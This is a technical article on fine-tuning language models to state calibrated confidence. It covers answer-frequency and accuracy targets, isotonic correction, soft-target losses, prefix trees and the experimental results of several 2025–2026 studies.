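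The targets differ most when nearly every trace makes the same mistake. If 98 of 100 traces give one wrong answer, the agreement target for that answer is 0.98. The accuracy target is at most 0.02, which trains the model to have low confidence on this question. The corrected target might be 0.90 or 0.95, the same as for a correct answer that 98 traces agree on. Correction makes confidence right on average at each level of agreement, but it can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones with the same agreement.

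The accuracy target has a different weakness. It would also be 0.27 if A were correct and had 27 traces, while B were wrong and had 62. A model trained to write "A, 27%" in one case and "B, 27%" in the other would report its chance of success on the question, but a reader would probably take the number as the chance that the written answer is right.

### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

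Yang and colleagues distinguish question-level confidence from answer-level confidence. Question-level confidence, which they call expected accuracy, is the probability that a newly sampled reply will be correct. Answer-level confidence is the probability that a particular answer is correct. Anyone with the answer key would assign 1 to B and 0 to A, but the question-level probability would still be 0.27.

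The two differ even for a perfectly calibrated model without the key. Suppose that across all questions with frequencies of 0.62, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.03, each answer is right exactly that often. The most frequent answer then has a 62% chance of being right. A random attempt has a lower chance, because it sometimes lands on one of the less likely answers:

$$0.62^2+0.27^2+0.08^2+0.03^2=0.46.$$

The accuracy targets for these questions would be 0.62 when the most frequent answer is correct, 0.27 when the second most frequent is correct, and so on, and would average 0.46. A model that can't tell the questions apart would learn to report 0.46, which is the correct probability for a random attempt but too low for the most frequent answer and too high for every other one.

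The choice also affects how an experimenter should read a Brier score. Let $\mu$ be the expected accuracy on a question, $s$ the reported confidence, and $c$ equal 1 if a sampled reply is right and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues show that

$$(s-\mu)^2=\mathbb E\bigl[(s-c)^2\bigr]-\mu(1-\mu).$$

In the example, a report of 0.27 is perfect by the question-level measure on the left. Its expected Brier score against individual replies is still 0.197, all of which comes from randomness in the replies.

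Question-level confidence helps in deciding how much computation to use. With a success rate of 0.27, four independent attempts have a 72% chance of including at least one correct answer. Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of 16 replies from Qwen3-8B would be correct on MATH-500. Predictions based only on whether a single sampled reply was right had a mean squared error of 0.125. A small classifier trained on accuracy targets reduced it to 0.027. Deciding whether to act on a particular answer requires answer-level confidence, which corrected frequencies are meant to provide.

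### Isotonic regression, step by step

Isotonic regression maps frequency to probability, assuming only that a more frequent answer is never less likely to be right. For questions with known answers, the developer records each option's frequency and whether it is correct. The next table shows made-up results for 350 four-option questions, or 1,400 options. Options that were never sampled are included with a frequency of zero.

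| Answer frequency | Options | Correct | Share correct | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 800 | 48 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.15–0.40 | 200 | 72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.40–0.55 | 100 | 47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.55–0.65 | 100 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.65–0.80 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Over 0.80 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The algorithm moves up the column of shares until it reaches a drop, from 0.48 to 0.40. It merges these two groups, which together have 88 correct options out of 200, or 0.44. This creates a new drop, from 0.47 in the group below to 0.44, so the algorithm merges that group too, giving 135 out of 300, or 0.45. No drops remain, so it stops.

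In practice, the algorithm usually starts with individual answers scored 0 or 1 instead of groups, but the merging works the same way. *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) describes it as repeatedly averaging neighboring scores that are out of order. The result is a step function that never decreases. Each flat step loses some information because different frequencies get the same value. Here, an answer with a frequency of 0.42 and one with 0.78 both get 0.45.

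*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) used this method on frequencies from 100 samples per question, with 20,000 questions in each of two datasets. For one of the models, training on corrected frequencies gave better discrimination between right and wrong answers than training on raw ones. The questions used to fit the map should be new to the model. If the model has already seen their answers in training, its frequent answers will be right more often than on new questions, and the map will give probabilities that are too high.

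### Corrected frequencies need not sum to one

In the running example, the map gives 0.45 for A, 0.36 for B, and 0.06 each for C and D, which add up to 0.93. For a question with frequencies of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the corrected values are 0.95, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, which add up to 1.13. The totals average exactly one across all 350 questions because merging groups doesn't change the number of correct options, but the total for any single question need not be one.

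The usual fix is to divide each corrected value by their total so that they sum to 1, which turns the 0.95 into 0.84. But 95% of the options in that group were right, so 0.84 is too low. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) argues against this division because it partly undoes the correction. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, warns that correcting each class separately can also distort the probabilities relative to one another.

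*Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (Arad and Rosset, 2025) proposes isotonic methods that account for the requirement that probabilities sum to one while fitting the calibration map. These methods consistently improved log-loss and ECE on text and image classification. The classifiers choose from a fixed set of classes, so the result may not carry over to sampled answers, whose candidates change with every question.

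Whether the total matters depends on what the developer wants to train. To train a stated confidence in one answer, the developer can use 0.45 as it is. Soft targets for option probabilities must sum to one, so the developer has to divide by the total or use a method that handles the total directly. For open-ended questions, a total below one may be correct, because the right answer may not appear in any trace. Dividing by the total would then hide the chance that every sampled answer is wrong.

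### Reducing the traces to one uncertainty score

Some agreement targets keep only a single number, one of the agreement measures described earlier. The top answer's frequency, for example, is 0.6 whether ten traces split 6–4 or 6–1–1–1–1. Entropy distinguishes the two splits, but its value depends on how the developer groups or compares the replies.

Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, tested whether the choice of uncertainty score affects what a model learns. They sampled 20 replies per question from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trained it to state its uncertainty, changing only the score used as the target. One target used the frequency of the most common answer. Another, semantic entropy, grouped replies by meaning and took the entropy of the groups. A third, kernel language entropy, replaced the groups with graded similarities between texts. Graded similarities make the score smoother,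 but they can treat options A and B, or the numbers 52 and 53, as nearly the same answer.

The paper's own target, SAGE, starts from the same text similarities and reduces them by a fifth when two replies have different final answers. It then computes an entropy that is low when the replies are alike. In the table of main results, the last three columns show the rank correlation between confidence and reliability, where higher is better.

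| Target | Brier, MMLU-Pro | Brier, MATH-500 | Brier, TriviaQA | Rank, MMLU-Pro | Rank, MATH-500 | Rank, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer's frequency | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.123 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| SAGE | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

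SAGE has the best Brier scores, but they probably don't measure whether confidence matches correctness. When Shi and colleagues repeated the training on larger models, ECE was almost identical to the gap between average stated uncertainty and the average SAGE target (0.063 and 0.062 for the 3-billion-parameter model). This suggests Shi and colleagues scored calibration against sampled agreement. If so, a low Brier score means that the model learned to reproduce the target, which it could do while being confidently wrong.

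The ranking results are more relevant to correctness. SAGE ranked much better than the other targets on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. On MATH-500, the plain frequency of the top answer ranked slightly better, but the test had only 100 questions, too few to distinguish 0.52 from 0.46.

An entropy is also not a probability, so its scale depends on the developer's settings. Shi and colleagues varied how much similarity they kept between replies with different answers. The average target on the same MATH-500 questions was 0.19 when they set that similarity to zero and 0.47 when they didn't reduce it. Neither figure estimates how often the model is wrong. A developer would still have to correct such a score against known answers to use it as a probability, and the experiment didn't include a corrected-frequency or accuracy target for comparison. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "stable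 but wrong".

### The case for training without labels

Agreement targets don't require an answer key, so a developer can build them from the kinds of questions users ask, even in fields where reference answers are expensive or don't exist. There is also evidence that a model's agreement with itself is correlated with correctness strongly enough to be useful for training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, used agreement among sampled answers to improve Qwen3 models at competition math. For each problem they sampled eight traces and accepted the most common answer as a pseudo-label if at least half the traces gave it. They trained the model on the traces that disagreed with this label, moving its next-token probabilities toward those it produces when given one of the agreeing solutions. With reasoning mode off, the 8-billion-parameter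 model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.3. The same general method with reference solutions reached 52.0. Both of these final scores come from the best of several checkpoints on those benchmarks, and the paper has no repeated runs, so the small advantage over reference solutions is uncertain.

Li and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels on 64 training problems. About 94% of the problems (60) received a label, and 86.7% of those labels matched the reference answer, leaving 8 wrong. With so few problems, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 24%. Fewer than 10% of the usable traces disagreed with the most common answer to their problem, so average agreement was above 90%, somewhat higher than the labels' accuracy on this sample.

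When Li and colleagues raised the agreement threshold from 50% to 90% in a separate test, the average score fell from 57.1 to 44.4. A strict threshold leaves few disagreeing traces to learn from, so the drop doesn't show that the stricter labels were less accurate.

Critics can object that label-free targets teach consistency rather than truth. Li and colleagues concede that majority voting reproduces whichever answer the model already gives most often. In their study, 52 of the 60 labels were correct, which is enough to raise accuracy. The wrong labels do more harm to calibration, because a model that learns high confidence from all 60 also learns it for the 8 wrong answers. Training toward the majority can also make the model give those wrong answers more often, so frequencies sampled afterward would overstate their chance of being right even more.

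The reply is strongest where a model's common mistakes are systematic, and weaker where its answer frequencies already track accuracy, as with base models that answer directly. A second model may help developers distinguish these cases without an answer key. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Two models can still share a misconception, so developers need some known answers to measure how often the models are right when they agree.

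Corrected frequencies are a compromise between the two positions. The developer needs known answers to fit the map, but can then apply it to any number of unlabeled questions of the same kind. Hager and colleagues did not test whether this reduces the number of labeled questions needed, because they used the same labeled questions to fit the map and to create most of the training examples.

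## How soft targets are trained alongside ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the correct answer to each training question. A developer who also has the sampled traces can add a loss term that pulls the model's probability for each answer toward how often that answer appears in them.

### The combined loss and its best output

Let $f_j$ be the frequency of answer $j$, $s_j$ the probability the model gives that answer in a single pass, and $y$ the correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the sampled distribution to the model's is

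$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,s)=\sum_j f_j\log\frac{f_j}{s_j}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The combined loss puts a weight $\alpha$ on the correct answer and the remaining weight on this divergence:

$$L=-\alpha\log s_y+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,s).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and setting it to 0 trains the model on the sampled distribution alone. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) used weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with target distributions from teacher models.

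To find the output that minimizes the loss, split the divergence into $\sum_j f_j\log f_j$ and $-\sum_j f_j\log s_j$. The first part doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. What remains is

$$-\sum_j m_j\log s_j,\qquad m_j=\alpha\,\mathbf 1[j=y]+(1-\alpha)f_j.$$

The values $m_j$ sum to one, so this is the cross-entropy loss with $m$ as its soft target, and the best output is $m$ itself, the weighted mixture of the two targets. For the 100-trace example, with B correct, the mixture is:

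| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled distribution | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Best output with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.434 | 0.489 | 0.056 | 0.021 |

B now leads, although only 27 traces reached it. With these weights, the correct answer leads whenever its frequency is less than 0.43 (0.3/0.7) below that of the most frequent wrong answer. If 98 of 100 traces gave the same wrong answer, that answer would get 0.686 and the correct one at most 0.314.

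The loss can't fall to zero while the two targets disagree. In the example, it is still 0.28 at the best output, so training that levels off there hasn't necessarily failed. If the KL term put the model's distribution first, the best output would no longer be the mixture, and the term would be infinite whenever the model gave any probability to an answer that no trace reached.

The developer must also choose which tokens $s$ covers. If $s$ covers only the four option letters, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, training adjusts how the model divides probability among the letters but not how likely it is to reply with a letter. If $s$ covers the whole vocabulary, training adjusts both.

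### Questions the model cannot tell apart

The mixture is the best output for a question that the model can recognize individually. On a new question, the model must rely on what it learned from similar ones. Suppose 100 training questions all have answer frequencies of 0.62, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.03, and the model can't distinguish the ones it will get right from the ones it will get wrong. It must then give the same probabilities for all of them, and the best probabilities to give are the average of their mixtures.

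| | Most frequent answer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it is correct | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Sampled frequency | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Best output with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.569 | 0.294 | 0.092 | 0.045 |

A calibrated model would report the first row. Ordinary fine-tuning in principle teaches it to do so, because the all-or-nothing targets average out to the true accuracy. The sampled frequency overstates the top answer's accuracy by 0.17. With a weight of 0.7 on the frequencies, the best output still overstates it by 0.12.

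The argument for keeping the frequencies is that correct answers are a noisy signal when the model learns from only a few similar questions. Let $a$ be the top answer's true accuracy, $b$ the gap between its frequency and that accuracy, and $n$ the number of questions the model treats as alike. If the frequencies have no sampling error, the expected squared error of the learned probability is

$$\alpha^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2b^2.$$

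The first term is the noise from the correct answers and the second is the bias from the frequencies. The total is smallest when

$$\alpha=\frac{b^2}{b^2+a(1-a)/n}.$$

| Questions treated as alike | Best $\alpha$ when the frequency is 0.62 and accuracy is 0.45 | Best $\alpha$ when the frequency is 0.62 and accuracy is 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

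So no single weight is right for every dataset. A weight of 0.3 is best for about four similar questions in the first case and about 42 in the second. A developer can't observe $n$ directly, and it varies by kind of question, so in practice the developer has to choose the weight by trying several values on held-out questions. Using corrected frequencies reduces $b$, which lowers the best weight on the correct answer.

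A similar trade-off arises in knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) analyzes it as a trade-off between bias and variance. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats the teacher as a source of labels that may be biased but reduce overfitting, because they vary less than the original labels. The comparison with answer frequencies is imperfect because the teacher in that analysis learned from the correct labels, which removed some of its errors. Raw frequencies come from a model that may never have been trained on the correct answers.

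### Answers of several tokens

An option letter is one token, so a developer can compare the model's probabilities for the letters directly with the target. Longer answers need a target for each token. The developer can compute these targets with a prefix tree, in which answers with the same beginning share a path.

Suppose 50 traces end in 18, 30 in 12 and 20 in 180, and the model writes one digit per token. The targets are:

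| Written so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1" 1.00 |
| 1 | "8" 0.70, "2" 0.30 |
| 18 | end of answer 0.71, "0" 0.29 |
| 12 | end of answer 1.00 |
| 180 | end of answer 1.00 |

Each token's target is the total frequency of the answers that continue with that token, divided by the total frequency of all answers that begin with the tokens so far. After 18, for example, the target for ending the answer is 0.50/0.70 ≈ 0.71. Multiplying the targets along a path gives the answer's frequency, which for 18 is 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50. Without an end token in the tree, the model would have no target for stopping at 18 instead of continuing to 180.

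Training on the tree is equivalent to training on whole answers. Suppose that after "1" the model gives "8" and "2" a probability of 0.50 each, and that after "18" it ends the answer with probability 0.90. Its probabilities for 18, 12 and 180 are then 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the KL divergence from the sampled distribution is 0.177. In the tree, the divergence is 0.082 after "1" and 0.135 after "18". Weighting the second by the 70% of traces that reach it gives the same total, 0.082 + 0.70 × 0.135 = 0.177.

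Real trees can have too many branches to visit at every training step. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, drew one answer at a time from the target distribution and averaged the divergences along its path. Averaging gives each point on a longer answer's path less weight, but the best output stays the same because a sufficiently flexible model can bring every divergence to zero.

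A prefix tree stores exact strings, so after merging "18", "18.00" and "eighteen", the developer has to choose one of them to represent the group. The other wordings get a target probability of zero, so the model learns a format along with the distribution. This works for numbers and short names but is awkward for answers in full sentences.

### Soft targets compared with sampled answers

A simpler method trains on the sampled answers as ordinary text, using standard fine-tuning software and no prefix tree. In the running example, the developer removes the reasoning and writes 100 short training examples, all with the same question, of which 62 answer A, 27 answer B, 8 answer C and 3 answer D. The average cross-entropy over these examples is $-\sum_j f_j\log s_j$, so the best output is the same as with a soft target. Adding 43 more copies of the correct answer, B, raises its share to 70 of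 143 examples (0.49) and lowers A's to 62 of 143 (0.43), which reproduces the 0.3/0.7 mixture almost exactly.

Training on one sampled answer at a time is noisy because each example pushes the model toward a single answer, and only the average over many examples has the right proportions. A soft target provides the whole distribution at every step.

Baldelli and colleagues compared the two methods, which they call soft-target and hard-target Calibration Fine-Tuning. Their targets were distributions specified in the prompt, not a model's own answers. Each prompt gave a distribution and its parameters, and the model had to reply with one random number from it and nothing else. They trained on 1,988 prompts covering 24 families of distributions, including the Gaussian and the binomial, and held out 12 other families. Some held-out families, such as a Gaussian cut off at both ends, closely resemble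 a training family, while others, such as a mixture with four separate peaks, differ more.

The experiment covered 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Soft-target training took 189 steps, while training on sampled answers, with 32 draws per prompt, took 1,988.

For each held-out prompt, Baldelli and colleagues generated 1,000 numbers, sorted them and measured how far they were on average from where the target distribution would put them. They divided this distance by the width of the range that contains the middle 90% of the target, so a score of 0.10 means the numbers were off by a tenth of that width on average. The table shows the four models that they also trained on soft targets for about as many steps as with the other method.

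| Model | Before training | Soft targets, 189 steps | Soft targets, 2,016 steps | Sampled answers, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.156 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.099 | 0.112 |

Both methods reduced the error for nearly all 12 models, typically by a factor of two to four. Before training, a few extreme numbers roughly doubled gpt-oss-20b's error. On the held-out families, the two methods differed by less than the margin of error, which accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Soft targets brought the next-token probabilities about as close to the target as training on sampled answers did, in roughly a tenth of the steps. This suggests that soft targets are more efficient, but training on sampled answers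 might have been equally fast, since nobody tried it with fewer steps.

Adjusting the temperature was not an adequate substitute for training. It can't change the order of a model's next-token probabilities. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, 10 of the 12 untrained models did worse than both of their trained versions.

The choice of training distributions seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Baldelli and colleagues also reimplemented an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues (2024). Its loss is minimized by the same output as theirs, but its training data contain only requests for uniform choices from lists, such as fruits or countries. On the held-out families, its KL divergence from the target was 2.7 to 5.7 times that of soft-target training, despite about seven times as many steps. They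 suspect that the uniform targets caused the gap. If so, a developer who trains on answer frequencies should include questions whose sampled answers split in many different ways, not mainly questions on which nearly all the traces agree.

The training also damaged some models' arithmetic. On 100 questions from GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 62% to 2% after training on soft targets and to 3% after training on sampled answers. Qwen3-1.7B dropped from 69% to 48% after the short soft-target run but scored 69% after the long one, and Qwen3-14B didn't get worse. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with reasoning turned off, may have taught the models to write shorter replies. Training a model to give answer probabilities in a single pass carries a similar risk if the model must still reason on other tasks.

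These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to match a distribution it can work out from the prompt. A factual question doesn't specify a distribution, so to report 0.60 for Melbourne, the model has to estimate how often its own reasoning would lead to that answer. Baldelli and colleagues say they did not study this kind of uncertainty.

### Training a written number or phrase

Stated confidence is text, so a developer can add it after an answer and fine-tune on the combined text. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sampled ten traces for each GSM8K training question and calculated the percentage that were correct. They then trained the model to write this percentage, a multiple of ten from 0 to 100, after its reasoning and answer.

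Confidence phrases work the same way once the developer assigns each one a probability range, such as 0.8 to 1 for "very likely". A soft target over phrases may need a prefix tree, because "very likely" and "very unlikely" start with the same word. A soft target over percentages may also need one if the model writes each digit as a separate token.

If the loss covers the whole reply, training also teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. Jang and colleagues prevented this by masking the loss, which means counting only the tokens in the confidence span $T_c$:

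$$L_{\text{conf}}=-\sum_{t\in T_c}\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t},x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The model's reasoning and answer serve as context when it predicts the confidence, but the loss doesn't train it to reproduce them.

Masking doesn't freeze the rest of the reply, because the same weights produce every token. After this training, the average GSM8K reply from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct grew from 227 to 289 tokens, although the loss covered only the confidence. A developer who wants the reasoning and answer to stay as they were can add a penalty over their positions, $T_r$:

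$$L=L_{\text{conf}}+\lambda\sum_{t\in T_r}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid w_{<t},x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid w_{<t},x)\bigr).$$

At each position, the penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the model being trained with those of the original model. The trained model's distribution comes first, so the penalty is especially large when that model gives high probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the original. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the reasoning closer to the original but leaves less freedom to learn the confidence.

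The need for the penalty depends on where the model states its confidence. When Jang and colleagues had the model state it before reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and it fell sharply without the penalty. When the confidence came at the end, training without the penalty improved both accuracy and calibration. One explanation is that the number becomes context for the reasoning and answer only when it comes first. The prompt also mattered, since training collapsed when Jang and colleagues removed the question asking for confidence and had the model write the number directly after its answer.

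Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead trained on the whole reply. They started from a base model, which presumably had to learn how to reason and format its answer from the same examples. But when the reasoning is long, the confidence makes up only a tiny share of the loss. If the reasoning and answer take 500 tokens and the confidence takes two, the confidence accounts for 0.4% of the loss terms. For one of their models, Xi and colleagues gave the final confidence tokens extra weight. In this example, a weight of 50 would raise the confidence tokens' share to 17%.

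Reasoning models often mention a confidence while they are still thinking, and this can contradict their final number. When Xi and colleagues changed the final number, they therefore changed the one in the reasoning too. In one trace, the model wrongly named York, rather than Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gave 85% confidence in both places. They replaced both numbers with 66%, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A second language model then rated whether the wording fit the new number, and only traces with the top rating were used for training. The new numbers came from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. For comparison, Xi and colleagues ran the same procedure with accuracy targets and with answer frequencies.

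### Why greedy decoding gives the most common number

Cross-entropy treats numbers as unrelated labels. If the target is 45, the loss depends only on the probability of writing 45, so it is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 44 or on 5.

This is a problem when similar examples have different targets. Suppose the model cannot distinguish ten examples, four with a target of 90% and the other six with targets of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives 90 a probability of 0.4 and each of the other numbers 0.1. Greedy decoding picks the most probable number, so the model outputs 90% every time, although the average target is 57%.

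The effect is strongest when each target records whether a single answer was right, as 100% or 0%. If the model is right on 57% of a group of similar questions, it will learn to say 100% on all of them. Replacing percentages with coarser phrases doesn't necessarily help. If the ten targets above are relabelled "low" (up to 33%), "medium" (up to 66%) and "high" (above 66%), the most common label is still "high", although the average target of 57% is "medium".

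If the model samples the number instead of choosing the most probable one, the average over many replies is right, but each number is random. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives 57% directly. However, this requires access to the token probabilities, and the model would still write 90%.

A different loss solves the problem during training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the model's probability $\pi_k$ of writing each whole percentage $k$ and use what they call the tokenized Brier score:

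$$\sum_{k=0}^{100}\pi_k\left(c-\frac{k}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer is correct with probability $a$, the expected cost of writing $k$ is $(k/100-a)^2+a(1-a)$, by the same algebra as for the ordinary Brier score. When $a$ is 0.57, writing 57 costs 0.245 and writing 90 costs 0.354. The total loss is an average of these costs, weighted by $\pi_k$, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the cheapest number. Greedy decoding then gives the number closest to the true chance of being correct. This result describes the minimum of the loss, and actual training may stop short of it.

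ConfTuner needs an answer key but no repeated sampling. Li, Wu and colleagues object that sampled targets take a lot of compute and add noise. They are right about the compute, but a single right-or-wrong outcome is much noisier than the share of correct answers among 100 traces. At an accuracy of 0.27, the variance is 0.197 for one outcome and 0.002 for the share. However, a developer who generates one reply per question instead of 100 can cover 100 times as many questions with the same number of replies.

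The two approaches are also compatible. If a developer replaces $c$ with a corrected frequency, the expected loss for writing $k$ becomes the squared distance between $k$ and the average target, plus a constant. A model trained this way would write 57% in the example above.

### Which answers to include

When developers fine-tune a model on its own traces, they often keep only those that reach the correct answer. If the model is being trained to state its confidence, this filtering removes many of the low-confidence examples. With ConfTuner's loss, every remaining example would have $c=1$, and the model would learn to say 100% every time. Corrected frequencies would still vary, but few low ones would be left. In the earlier example of 350 questions, 800 of the options had a corrected value of 0.06, and only 48 of these were correct. Filtering affects accuracy targets less, because the developer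 can calculate them from all the traces before discarding any. The target for B would still be 0.27, but questions that the model never answers correctly, whose target is zero, would have no traces left in the training data.

Keeping wrong answers in the training data can teach the model to give them if the loss covers the answer text. If A is wrong, training on all of "A, 45%" teaches the model to answer A as well as to state 45% confidence in it. Computing the loss only on the confidence tokens largely avoids this, because the model learns to rate its confidence in A without being directly trained to write A.

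Xi and colleagues kept wrong answers such as York while training on every token. Training on wrong answers would, on average, leave their frequency unchanged if they appeared in the training set exactly as often as the model already gives them. But Xi and colleagues generated their training traces at a temperature of 1.5 and tested the model at 0.6, so the training set probably included some wrong answers that the model would rarely give at the test temperature.

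The mix of answers also affects the confidence the model learns when it can't tell good answers from bad ones. In the running example, the corrected values are 0.45 for A, 0.36 for B, and 0.06 each for C and D. If the developer trains on every trace, the average target is 0.38. If the developer trains on each distinct answer only once, the average falls to 0.23, because the rare answers C and D count as much as A. That would be too low for the answers the model usually gives.

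## Experiments that train a model to state confidence in one answer

The simplest kind of confidence to train is a phrase or number attached to one answer, because the developer can write it into example replies and use ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers have based the target confidence on answer frequencies, the share of sampled answers that are correct, the model's own judgment of its answer, or its internal activations. In most of these experiments, training made a model much better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. There is less evidence on whether answers stated with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

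### Five phrases learned from 100 samples

Hager and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice datasets MMLU and SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. They calculated answer frequencies from 100 samples per question and corrected them by isotonic regression. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal parts and gave each a phrase, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". Each training reply contained a sampled line of reasoning, its answer and the matching phrase.

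The next table compares the trained models with the untrained ones. "Prompted" means the untrained model stated a confidence phrase when asked. "Clustering" means sampling 20 replies from the untrained model, grouping them by meaning and treating a wider spread across groups as lower confidence.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, clustering | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained |
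|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |

The trained models ranked their answers best in all four cases, using one reply per question instead of 20. Their advantage over clustering was large for Llama and small for Ministral. Hager and colleagues sorted the clustering scores into five categories to match the five phrases, which may have weakened that method's ranking. The phrases given by the untrained models were nearly useless. On SocialIQA, the untrained Llama was right 68% of the time when it stated the lowest confidence and 65% of the time when it stated the highest.

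Without the isotonic correction, the trained Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was only 0.680. The correction never reverses the order of two frequencies, so it probably affects AUROC by changing which of the five confidence phrases an answer gets. Suppose answers with a frequency of 0.85 are right 55% of the time and answers with a frequency of 0.99 are right 90% of the time. Without correction, both get "very high confidence", so the model can't learn to tell them apart. With correction, the less frequent answers get "medium confidence". For two smaller models whose frequencies already matched their accuracy, the correction made almost no difference.

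Hager and colleagues didn't report ECE, because it requires a number for each answer and a phrase has no obvious one. But each phrase stood for a known fifth of the scale, which allows a rough check. Answers with either of the top two phrases should be right 60% to 100% of the time, and they were right 76% to 83% of the time in the four tests. That is consistent with calibration, but it is weak evidence because the range is 40 points wide.

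Accuracy fell in every row of the table, most of all for Llama on MMLU. It is unclear how much of that fall came from the training. Other baselines using the same untrained Llama scored between 51% and 56% on MMLU, so accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt and on how the experimenters chose the answer.

Sampling took much more GPU time than training. For SocialIQA, sampling took 350 hours on A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning each model took three hours on two A100s.

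### A training set without low confidence

Hager and colleagues also varied the number of wrong answers per question in the training set. They ran this test with 1,000 samples per question on Instruct-T5, a small model they had instruction-tuned themselves.

| Wrong answers per question | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% |

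Including wrong answers improved the ranking slightly, but the first two per question each lowered accuracy by about four points. The main experiments therefore included at most one per question. Even with no wrong answers, AUROC reached 0.723, presumably because correct answers that appeared in few samples were still given low-confidence phrases.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a stricter filter removed almost all such examples. Cacioli sampled ten answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The accuracy target ranged from 5% when none of the ten answers were correct to 95% when all were. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, of which 963 (87%) had a target of 95%.

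After training, the model still stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of questions. Its AUROC on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, a result for which the registered plan called for stopping the project.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 893 whose most common answer was wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774. In a paired comparison, the gain over the untrained model was 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), somewhat less than the difference between the two AUROC figures. The result needs replication because Cacioli made the change after seeing the failure and tried it once on one model. A control supports the result. Another copy of the model, trained on the same answers but with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, had an AUROC of 0.501. Practice at writing 5% and 95% is therefore not enough unless the targets match the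 questions.

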